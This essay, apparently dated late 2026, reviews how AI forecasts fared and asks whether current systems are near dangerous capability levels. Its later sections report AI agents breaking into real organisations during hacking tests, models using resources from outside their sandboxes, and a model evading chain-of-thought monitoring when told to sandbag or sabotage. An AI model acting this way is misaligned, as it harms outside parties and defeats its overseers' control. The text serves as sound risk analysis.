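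Forecasters expected too much on only one test, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. They forecast a best score of 88%, but the actual best was 80.9%. Epoch AI was puzzled by the shortfall and doubted that faulty problems caused it. OpenAI has since audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the set, so even a perfect programmer might have scored below 88%.

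Even these forecasters expected only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, far short of the actual total.

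OpenAI rates its models' ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the survey also asked whether it would raise this rating from medium to high in 2025. The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. This isn't much of an error by itself, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. But many forecasters had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, and Epoch AI thinks they were wrong.

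The forecasters, who follow AI closely, underestimated what the biological weapons rating would show but overestimated how much the public would worry. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

### The mathematics question in the researcher survey

AI researchers' largest recorded forecasting error may be in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked them when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. If the proof holds, AI took 21 months to do what researchers expected to take about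 30 years, though formal validation could take several years.

If the proof fails, the verdict will depend on what counts as a major problem. By October, OpenAI had claimed solutions to hundreds of other long-standing problems, though few are as famous.

The 2054 date was odd even when researchers gave it, because the median date for HLMI in the same survey was 2042. Together, the dates imply that machines will do every task better than people, including mathematics, 12 years before they solve a famous mathematics problem. Researchers probably answered each question separately without checking that their answers were consistent.

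Todd himself had given only a 7% chance that AI would do this by the end of 2027. He thought there would be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

### How close was *AI 2027*?

The scenario *AI 2027* contains dozens of dated, checkable claims. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, graded these claims in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and expressed the result as a pace. A pace of 100% means the world is keeping up with the scenario, and 50% means it is moving half as fast.

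OpenAI's market value, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading companies reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI got there in October. The increase took about six months instead of two, which is roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. By August they put it at 70% to 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

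The range comes partly from how they combine the results. In February, grouping the predictions by category gave a pace of 58% to 66%, but counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The 80% time horizon is especially hard to score because the group had published a graph that didn't match its own model. METR's measurements were growing at 104% of the model's pace and 66% of the graph's.

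AI companies' revenue grew faster than in the scenario. OpenAI reached about $20 billion in annualised revenue in 2025, compared with $18 billion in the scenario, and the gap then widened. In the scenario, the largest AI company's revenue reaches $38 billion by September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion.

In February, AI's speed-up of AI research was behind the scenario, partly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was five months ahead. This reversal depends mostly on METR's uncertain estimate for one company, so it's weaker evidence than the revenue figures, which don't require guessing what would have happened without AI.

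### Company leaders' promises

Leaders of AI companies have missed several well-known deadlines. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small independent tracker, had settled five of the twelve predictions on its list and marked four as missed:

- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.
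- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks rather than a company leader, predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

The one success was a prediction of Olympiad gold by 2025, which the superforecasters had considered very unlikely.

Todd is kinder to the companies. He found that when their leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Amodei's claim about code roughly fits this pattern if we look only at his own company. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool, said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's own figure for May was lower, at over 80%, and AI companies are not typical employers of programmers.

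Todd's rule is too loose to be much use for planning. That January, Amodei also said that AI was six to 12 months away from handling most software engineering from start to finish. If such predictions take up to three times as long as stated, this one could come true between July 2026 and January 2029.

Whether a prediction counts as correct also depends on who grades it. AI Forecast Ledger marked Altman's prediction about agents joining the workforce as a miss. *AI 2027* had said that in 2025 AIs would function "more like employees", and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that passage as fairly accurate. Both verdicts are defensible, because programmers were handing real work to agents while most other workers weren't. Predictions this vague are weak evidence of whether AI is ahead of schedule.

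### Driverless cars

Predictions about driverless cars were usually more specific, and they failed badly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks tracks twenty that major executives made around 2017. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that eighteen of the deadlines had passed by the end of 2025 and none of the promises had come true. Some were seven years overdue, so Todd's rule of thumb for AI companies would have failed here too.

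By the end of 2025, Google's sister company Waymo was carrying paying passengers in five US cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Its rivals did worse. General Motors closed its taxi service, Cruise, after one of the cars dragged an injured pedestrian. Tesla's chief executive said in October 2025 that its Austin service would grow to 500 cars that year, but a month later he spoke of doubling a fleet of about 30. Each Tesla that carried paying customers still had an employee in the front.

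Waymo's cars also need more help than passengers can see. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many stopped at dark traffic lights and waited for remote staff to confirm what to do. The staff couldn't keep up with the requests, and the cars blocked junctions.

Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from the early days of GPT-4, explains why fast progress and long delays can go together. Engineers discover some of the difficulties of self-driving only after they have solved others. A car has to stay in its lane before it can encounter rubbish blowing across the road, and it has to drive many miles before it encounters a fire crew's hoses. One Cruise car drove into a construction site and stopped in wet concrete. The essay argues that AGI is a similar problem, so each success will reveal more work and estimates based on current progress will be too early.

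The argument explains the delay in driverless cars well, but it doesn't justify expecting the same delay everywhere. A car that makes one bad mistake in a million miles may kill someone, but a mathematician can throw away a hundred failed proofs and keep the one that works. AI has progressed faster than expected where people can easily check its work and discard the failures, and slower where they can't.

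### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, and he has reviewed them every year since. He thinks they have held up pretty well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic, though many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic.

Brooks predicted that the "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from a paper that somebody had already written. Large language models fit this prediction because their key paper appeared in 2017, but Brooks admits that he had no idea what the next big thing would be. His caution about robots has held up better than the industry's promises. In 2018, he said that no robot would be able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he noted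 that nobody had yet shown a robot that could reliably do even one of these tasks.

The format of Brooks's predictions helps his score. Many say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they can fail only if it happens sooner. For example, he predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he counts the prediction as correct, though he admits it was probably far too optimistic.

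Waymo is the clearest problem for his forecasts. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let people choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like this, eight years early. He doesn't count it as a miss because remote staff help the cars, and because the cars are more selective than human drivers about where they stop. But he now counts services with remote help when judging another prediction, that driverless taxis won't reach 50 big US cities before 2028. If he applied that standard to both, whether the 2032 prediction has failed would depend on how much it matters that a Waymo sometimes drops him a short walk from his house.

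### Why did test scores rise faster than economic effects?

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models become more impressive as fast as people with early timelines expect, but more useful only as fast as those with late timelines expect.

Tests are easier for AI than jobs are. RE-Bench, for example, gives a model a well-defined problem and a score that shows whether its changes helped. But a researcher at an AI company works on several problems at once in a program with millions of lines of code, and may not find out for months whether an idea worked. Developers can also train their models on the kinds of tasks in a popular test, so scores on it may rise faster than general ability.

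Peter Cappelli of the Wharton business school, who studies workplaces before and after they adopt AI, reports that it is spreading slowly and hasn't taken over many jobs, partly because good tools are expensive to introduce (Cappelli 2026). Consumers have been slow to adopt AI agents as well. According to Observer, agents that browse the web have struggled to attract users, and a trial that let people buy Walmart goods inside ChatGPT had disappointing results. *AI 2027* got this right when it predicted that personal assistants would have trouble finding widespread use in 2025 while agents for programming and research took off.

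AI companies' revenue beat nearly every forecast, which seems to contradict this because revenue is an economic measure. But it started from almost nothing, and $100 billion a year is about a third of one per cent of US GDP, so the companies can grow several-fold without economists seeing much change in national output.

Forecasters could have underestimated how much people use AI at work and still be right that its effect wouldn't yet show up in figures for the whole economy. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% that most forecasters expected. If AI cut the time those tasks take by a quarter, it would save about 1.4% of all working time, and workers would spend some of that checking its answers.

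### Why forecasters expected too little

Todd's main explanation is that he didn't trust the recent trend. AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, but in early 2025 nobody could be sure this would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and the new. The faster rate continued, and he had also given too little weight to a further speed-up.

A small error in a growth rate soon becomes a large error in the forecast. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, but a forecaster assumes five and a half, the midpoint between four and the older figure of seven. After 16 months, the horizon will have grown 16-fold, while the forecast will have predicted growth of only about 7.5-fold.

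Hedging between the two trends was reasonable at the time, because there were few measurements from the faster period. A forecaster who hedges will be wrong whichever trend continues, but less wrong than someone who relies entirely on the other one. Hedging became a mistake only after more results had come in. Todd says that he had corrected this mistake by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. Even Kokotajlo and colleagues found that programming agents improved faster than they expected in the winter of 2025–26.

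His other mistake was to treat test scores as if they rose in a straight line. While scores are low, steady progress tends to multiply them, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Four more doublings would take a score from 4% to 64%, while adding two points each time would take it only to 12%. The doubling has to slow down as scores approach 100%, but a forecaster who waits for a score to look impressive before expecting rapid gains will expect them too late.

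### How much depends on the questions?

The conclusion that nearly everyone underestimated AI depends on which questions people asked. Test designers look for tasks that current models fail but future models might manage, because a test is useful only if it distinguishes between models. Questions about such tests are therefore likely to show fast progress. If forecasting panels had asked as many questions about household robots as about mathematics, forecasters would probably look less pessimistic. Collections of famous promises about AI have the opposite bias, because people remember the boldest claims and enjoy seeing them fail.

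Forecasters did better on a wider set of questions. The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, also asked researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as writing school essays. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the answers after ChatGPT had appeared and judged that, overall, researchers had been "just right". AI could write the essays by then, but it still couldn't fold laundry or beat people at the video game Angry Birds. That check came before the rapid progress since 2024, so a new one might find that the researchers underestimated the pace.

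The date of a review also affects its result. We know that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low as soon as AI passes it, but we can't know that it was too high until the year ends. A review in October 2026 will therefore overstate the share of forecasts that were too low. For example, Todd expected the leading AI companies to reach $225 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026. He now suspects that this was too high, but it can't count as a miss until January.

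## Are current AI systems far from a dangerous level?

As of late 2026, AI systems are not far from a dangerous level in cyber attack, but the answer differs for other dangers. OpenAI has concluded that one of its models can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. Systems from four companies broke into real organisations during tests. But Anthropic doesn't think its models have the abilities needed to create new kinds of biological weapon, and it rates the risk of catastrophe from AI acting against people's wishes as low. AI was far from posing any of these dangers in 2016, when the best-known sceptics spoke.

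### Overpopulation on Mars

The most quoted version of the claim comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* reproduces his explanation that either problem might be pressing in hundreds of years, but that he had no idea how to work on it productively now. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that he repeated the comparison at a conference that March. He added that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to sit on one.

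Ng thought the danger was distant. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he wrote that nearly all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. A program that learns to recognise spam this way doesn't make plans. A year later, according to Lynch (2017), he told an audience at Stanford that he saw no clear path to sentient AI.

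The point about supervised learning was fair in 2016 but soon became outdated. The night before Ng's conference talk, a Google program that relied on other kinds of learning had won at the board game Go, and Higginbotham's article already predicted that those methods would be more powerful. The point about sentience has little to do with most dangers, since a program can break into a bank's computers without having feelings.

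Ng considered job losses the real worry and predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years". Ten years later, AI had caused little measurable change in total employment, but AI systems had broken into several companies. Ng was talking about killer robots rather than hacking, but the problems have not arrived in the order he expected.

### A poll that asked about dates

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter by polling experts. In March 2016, the main professional society for AI researchers asked 193 of its fellows on his behalf when "we will achieve Superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5%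 chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

Etzioni took this to mean that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell objected that he hadn't asked about threats. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had himself answered "more than 25 years", even though he has long warned about advanced AI. Bostrom had asked the most cited AI researchers about harm, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic. Dafoe and Russell added that by Etzioni's reasoning we should also ignore the worst risks of climate change.

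In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He welcomed the agreement that claims about risk should rest on data, but didn't explain how a poll about dates could measure fear.

The ten years ended in March 2026 without a machine that met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so all 80 respondents were right about that period. But an AI can do serious harm long before it outdoes the best human minds in practically every field, so their correct forecast doesn't support the claim that AI is far from dangerous.

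### Sceptics about intelligence

Several prominent sceptics still argue mainly about intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity's existence was "complete B.S." He thinks language models lack abilities that a house cat has, including understanding the physical world and planning. Andrej Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because AI agents couldn't keep learning on the job as a new employee does.

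Gary Marcus also doubts that language models will lead to AGI, but he still thinks they are dangerous. He worries that people will put unreliable systems in charge of things that matter. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

Marcus is right to separate whether a system is a general intelligence from whether it is dangerous. Uneven ability is good evidence that a system isn't a general intelligence, but it is little evidence of how much harm the system can do with its strongest skills. Unevenness does make some dangers less likely, especially those that require a system to do many different things well over a long period without help.

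### The argument from slow adoption

The most developed case for calm comes from two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from 2025. They don't claim that AI is weak. *AI as Normal Technology* treats electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A technology passes through invention, innovation and diffusion. For AI, these are the creation of methods such as language models, the building of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Each stage has its own speed.
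2. Test scores measure progress in methods. They are poor evidence that a product will be useful, because a model that can do a task once may not do it reliably.
3. Where mistakes are costly, adoption lags decades behind what the methods can do, because organisations change slowly and regulators demand proof.
4. AI will therefore transform the economy over decades.
5. People will have time to deal with the risks as they appear, and should concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm.

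The first two premises have held up well. Test scores have risen far faster than economic effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on the essay, Narayanan uses an AI code editor to show the gap between a language model and a finished product. Companies had to build the editor before people could write simple apps with it. The third premise is plausible for hospitals and power stations.

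The step to the fifth premise is weaker. Slow adoption delays harms that come from adoption, such as a hospital relying on a faulty diagnosis. It doesn't delay an attack on the hospital by a criminal, who needs only one copy of the program and no regulator's approval. It also doesn't delay harm that happens while a company is still testing a model.

Stephens, in *AI as Normal Technology*, quotes the outline of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which shows that they analyse accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI behaving in ways its developers didn't intend) separately. They can fairly answer the objection about criminals by saying that defenders get better tools too, but that answer requires defenders to adopt AI quickly and doesn't depend on slow adoption.

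A May 2026 reply, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it isn't a reason to think the essay is false.

### Cyber attack

Instead of using one word for every danger, AI developers set separate capability thresholds. OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework, where the two levels for cyber attack are High and Critical. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

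- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. In August, it said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the Critical designation on 1 September, about seven months after the first High designation.

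Astra had a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On the new test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate assessments led by human experts, Astra got through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

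OpenAI was judging its own model, and a reputation for power may help to sell it. But the designation also led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and to restrict who could use its most advanced abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards might interrupt customers doing ordinary work.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, tested with its safeguards off, found 81.3%.

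The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out multi-step attacks on simulated company networks. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete such an attack, though only in a minority of its attempts. The simulation had no defenders to detect and respond to the attack, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-run company's network.

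Developers' findings also differ between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released three weeks after OpenAI's announcement, reported no sign that the model could develop new offensive capabilities. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks.

Much of this testing took place without the safeguards that protect the public. When OpenAI measured Astra's skill at building attacks, it used a level of access that most customers don't have. In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Separate programs that watch for misuse may stop many of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. An ordinary customer therefore gets a much less dangerous system than the one OpenAI rated. The results without safeguards still matter, because anyone who stole the model could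 try to remove them.

The same skill helps defenders. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox's developer, Mozilla, told Help Net Security that each round of work with Anthropic's models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. AI could make well-maintained software safer while leaving organisations that rarely update theirs worse off. These defensive uses affect how much damage AI will do, but they don't show that current systems are far from a dangerous level of ability.

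### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns help with making new ones. The company treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It said Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2, and that these limited its ability to replace scarce human experts.

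The result was the same for Mythos 5.2 in November. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the model's system card, which describes an exercise where teams of experts used the model on research problems, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and another involving rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days in the same exercise with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they couldn't have done the work in the 16 hours allowed.

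But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model misjudged how new its ideas were and cited papers that were only loosely relevant. Speeding up work on a plan that won't succeed adds little danger. thezvi agreed that the model fell short of CB-2, but complained that Anthropic hadn't said what result would have crossed the threshold. This is a serious weakness, because a developer without a fixed threshold can accept a small increase each time and never conclude that a model has crossed it.

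The best experimental evidence for the sceptics is a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those involved in making a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. The group with AI was not significantly more likely to complete the core tasks.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists. Practical laboratory skill is hard to learn from text. The trial is weaker evidence about late 2026, because models have improved a great deal since then, and it doesn't cover people who already have some training. Anthropic's exercise used a current model but asked experts for reports rather than laboratory work. Researchers can't directly test the most worrying case, in which a moderately skilled person uses a current model to make a known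 weapon.

It's doubtful that current models are far from dangerous when it comes to known weapons, although Anthropic's use of CB-1 is partly a precaution and the only randomised trial found no clear benefit to novices. Current models still fall short of a dangerous level for new weapons in their developer's judgement, but it's hard to tell by how much.

### Acting outside authorised limits

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected an intruder in its systems. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own AI was responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A group of OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company while taking a test of hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly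 to find out how the test was scored.

Other companies then disclosed similar cases:

| Disclosed | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic | Its models had broken into three organisations, as staff found by reviewing 141,000 test runs |
| 5 August | Meta | A model reached the internet because of a set-up error in a security test, and broke into a company |
| 18 September | Google | A model had broken into three companies in May, during a test of its hacking ability |

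KTVU also lists attempts in September to hack a Canadian government website. The research lab Transluce found that the attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

None of the cases on KTVU's list involved physical injury. The most concrete sign of wider effects came from Anthropic's disclosure. Harmful software that one model had published ran on 15 systems, according to the news agency Anadolu. These are real intrusions into people's property without their consent, but they are much less serious than an attack on a hospital or a power grid.

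The developers were testing hacking ability, so the models were supposed to attack something, but they attacked the wrong target. OpenAI also believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use, but they were not harmless, because the danger arose inside the companies, before customers were involved. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face attack as a sign of growing risk from AI systems. The company had paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its controls.

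Newer Anthropic models have stayed within the limits of a test environment more often than older ones. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running programs. In most scenarios, a model could complete its task only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, which is still more than 50 scenarios.

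OpenAI built a comparable test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs, while Astra did so in none. But OpenAI then halted the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns about unauthorised behaviour, so good behaviour in one model evidently doesn't guarantee that the next will behave well.

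Even a low rate of break-ins is a problem when companies run so many tests, because each one is serious. Anthropic found break-ins at three organisations in 141,000 runs.

### Automating AI research

AI that speeds up AI research is indirectly dangerous, because it could bring other dangers sooner than people can prepare for them. One of Anthropic's tests is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. In September the company reported that it had measured no such doubling and that Opus 5.5 was still far from being able to substitute for its research staff.

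METR's November assessment makes it harder to describe current AI systems as far from a dangerous level. METR estimated that AI research inside Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast as before, and possibly three times as fast. It attributed most of that speed-up to AI, so AI alone could have sped up research by less or more than a factor of two.

thezvi thinks Anthropic should have conceded as much in the system card for Mythos 5.2, which came out only days later. Part of the disagreement may be about which model they mean. METR's estimate was for a more advanced internal model, while the system card assessed the one that Anthropic was releasing. Both assessments could therefore be correct, but readers of the card would get too low an impression of how much AI was helping inside the company.

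METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic's report relied partly on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse, and it didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

Surveys can also exaggerate AI's contribution. METR (2026), reporting on its own survey, cites an earlier study in which people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent by 40 percentage points on average. So knowing that a survey was poor isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic's conclusion was too reassuring or too alarming.

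METR's own staff disagree about the size of the effect. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his personal view, has argued from Anthropic's figures that its researchers may be more than twice as productive with AI. A discussion of his argument turns on how much research time goes on things other than programming. Suppose programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster. The same work then takes

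0.5 + 0.5 / 8 ≈ 0.56

of the original time, which is a speed-up of about 1.8. Even instant programming would only double the pace, unless AI also helped with choosing experiments and interpreting results. One participant in the discussion described this limit from experience. Their team could test more product ideas than before, but found good ones about as often.

Anthropic is acting as if the danger were near. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will wait 14 days before letting newly trained models work on their successors. The company has also delayed the early training of its next model from November to January. According to Mathur, Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

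### Losing control

People lose control of an AI if it acts against their wishes and they can't stop it or undo what it has done. The sceptics of 2016 mostly had this danger in mind, and none of the systems in the incidents of 2026 came close to it. In July, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk of its new model as very low. By September, it had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm to low, because the break-ins had made the company less certain how its models behave.

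Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its assessment of "low" risk by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret, that the misbehaviour it knows about would do little expected harm, and that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. The report also argues that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent much of the damage from the remaining cases. The company says it could be wrong if, for example, models recognise tests more often than it believes or suddenly gain new abilities as they grow.

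Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox scenarios may therefore reflect better behaviour, more caution when the model suspects a test, or both.

OpenAI's findings on Astra are similarly mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside the company, in which Astra's actions raised about half as many serious warnings as Sol's. But Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI monitors its models partly by checking their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act, and Astra is better at controlling what appears there. It escaped detection when researchers told it to do badly on purpose, and sometimes when they told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

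Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so they measure its ability rather than its inclination. But the case for safety relies partly on the belief that models can't hide much, which is now harder to defend. Meanwhile, OpenAI has given the model more to do. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that use the model.

Current AI systems are probably far from permanently escaping human control. The evidence is that they have behaved well in tests and that none has permanently escaped so far, but the tests are becoming less informative.

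### How the answer depends on the year

"Current systems" means different systems each time someone uses the phrase, so the claim can become false without anyone changing the wording. My dates for when it stopped being true would be disputable, but the evidence suggests something like this:

| Danger | Are systems still far from it in late 2026? | When this changed |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into well-protected systems | No | Between February and September 2026 |
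| Helping to make known biological or chemical weapons | Doubtful | 2025, when OpenAI raised its rating to high |
| Helping to make new ones | Unclear | Threshold not reached, in Anthropic's judgement |
| Breaking into outside organisations without permission | No | Spring 2026 |
| Substantially speeding up AI research | No | After October 2025 |
| Escaping human control | Probably | No sign that it has |

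A sceptic who said in January 2026 that AI was far from OpenAI's Critical cyber level could have noted that the company had not yet treated any model even as High. By September, the sceptic's claim was wrong. It would be unfair to call the claim foolish because of what happened later, but it is just as unreasonable to repeat it in November using January's evidence.

Outsiders also learn about changes late. Google's model broke into three companies in May, but Google didn't disclose this until September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. Anyone who said in June that no AI had ever done this would have been wrong and unable to find out. The most advanced models are often hidden as well. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had built two successors to Mythos 5, and that its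 staff were already using the stronger one heavily.

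## When do people judge a machine human-like?

People judge separately whether a machine talks, thinks or feels like a person, and they give very different dates for each. People were attributing understanding to computer programs in the 1960s, long before any program could pass for a person. By early 2025, some language models could do so in a short typed conversation. Most people still doubt that AI has feelings, although about a fifth of American adults said in 2023 that some AI was already sentient.

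### ELIZA and LaMDA

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and used simple rules to turn the sentence into a reply. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. If someone typed "I am unhappy with my job", the program might ask how long they had been unhappy with their job. ELIZA could keep a conversation going this way without knowing anything about jobs, as a therapist can.

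Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. The tendency to attribute understanding or feeling to a program because it converses like a person is now called the ELIZA effect. The secretary knew ELIZA was a program, so the effect doesn't depend on mistaking a program for a human.

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, or able to have feelings. Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* notes that scientists and philosophers generally wouldn't agree with him. LaMDA had described having feelings, but a model trained on what people write about their feelings can produce such descriptions whether or not it has any.

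### The game Turing proposed

Alan Turing wanted a test that didn't require anyone to look inside the machine. In his original game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man pretends to be the woman. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five minutes and 70% in his prediction for the year 2000 were not the pass mark.

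In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) note that Turing didn't say who the interrogators should be, how much they should know or what they should gain by being right. Researchers have since settled on a version in which nobody pretends to be the other sex. The interrogator types to a person and a machine at the same time, both try to seem human, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably pick out the person.

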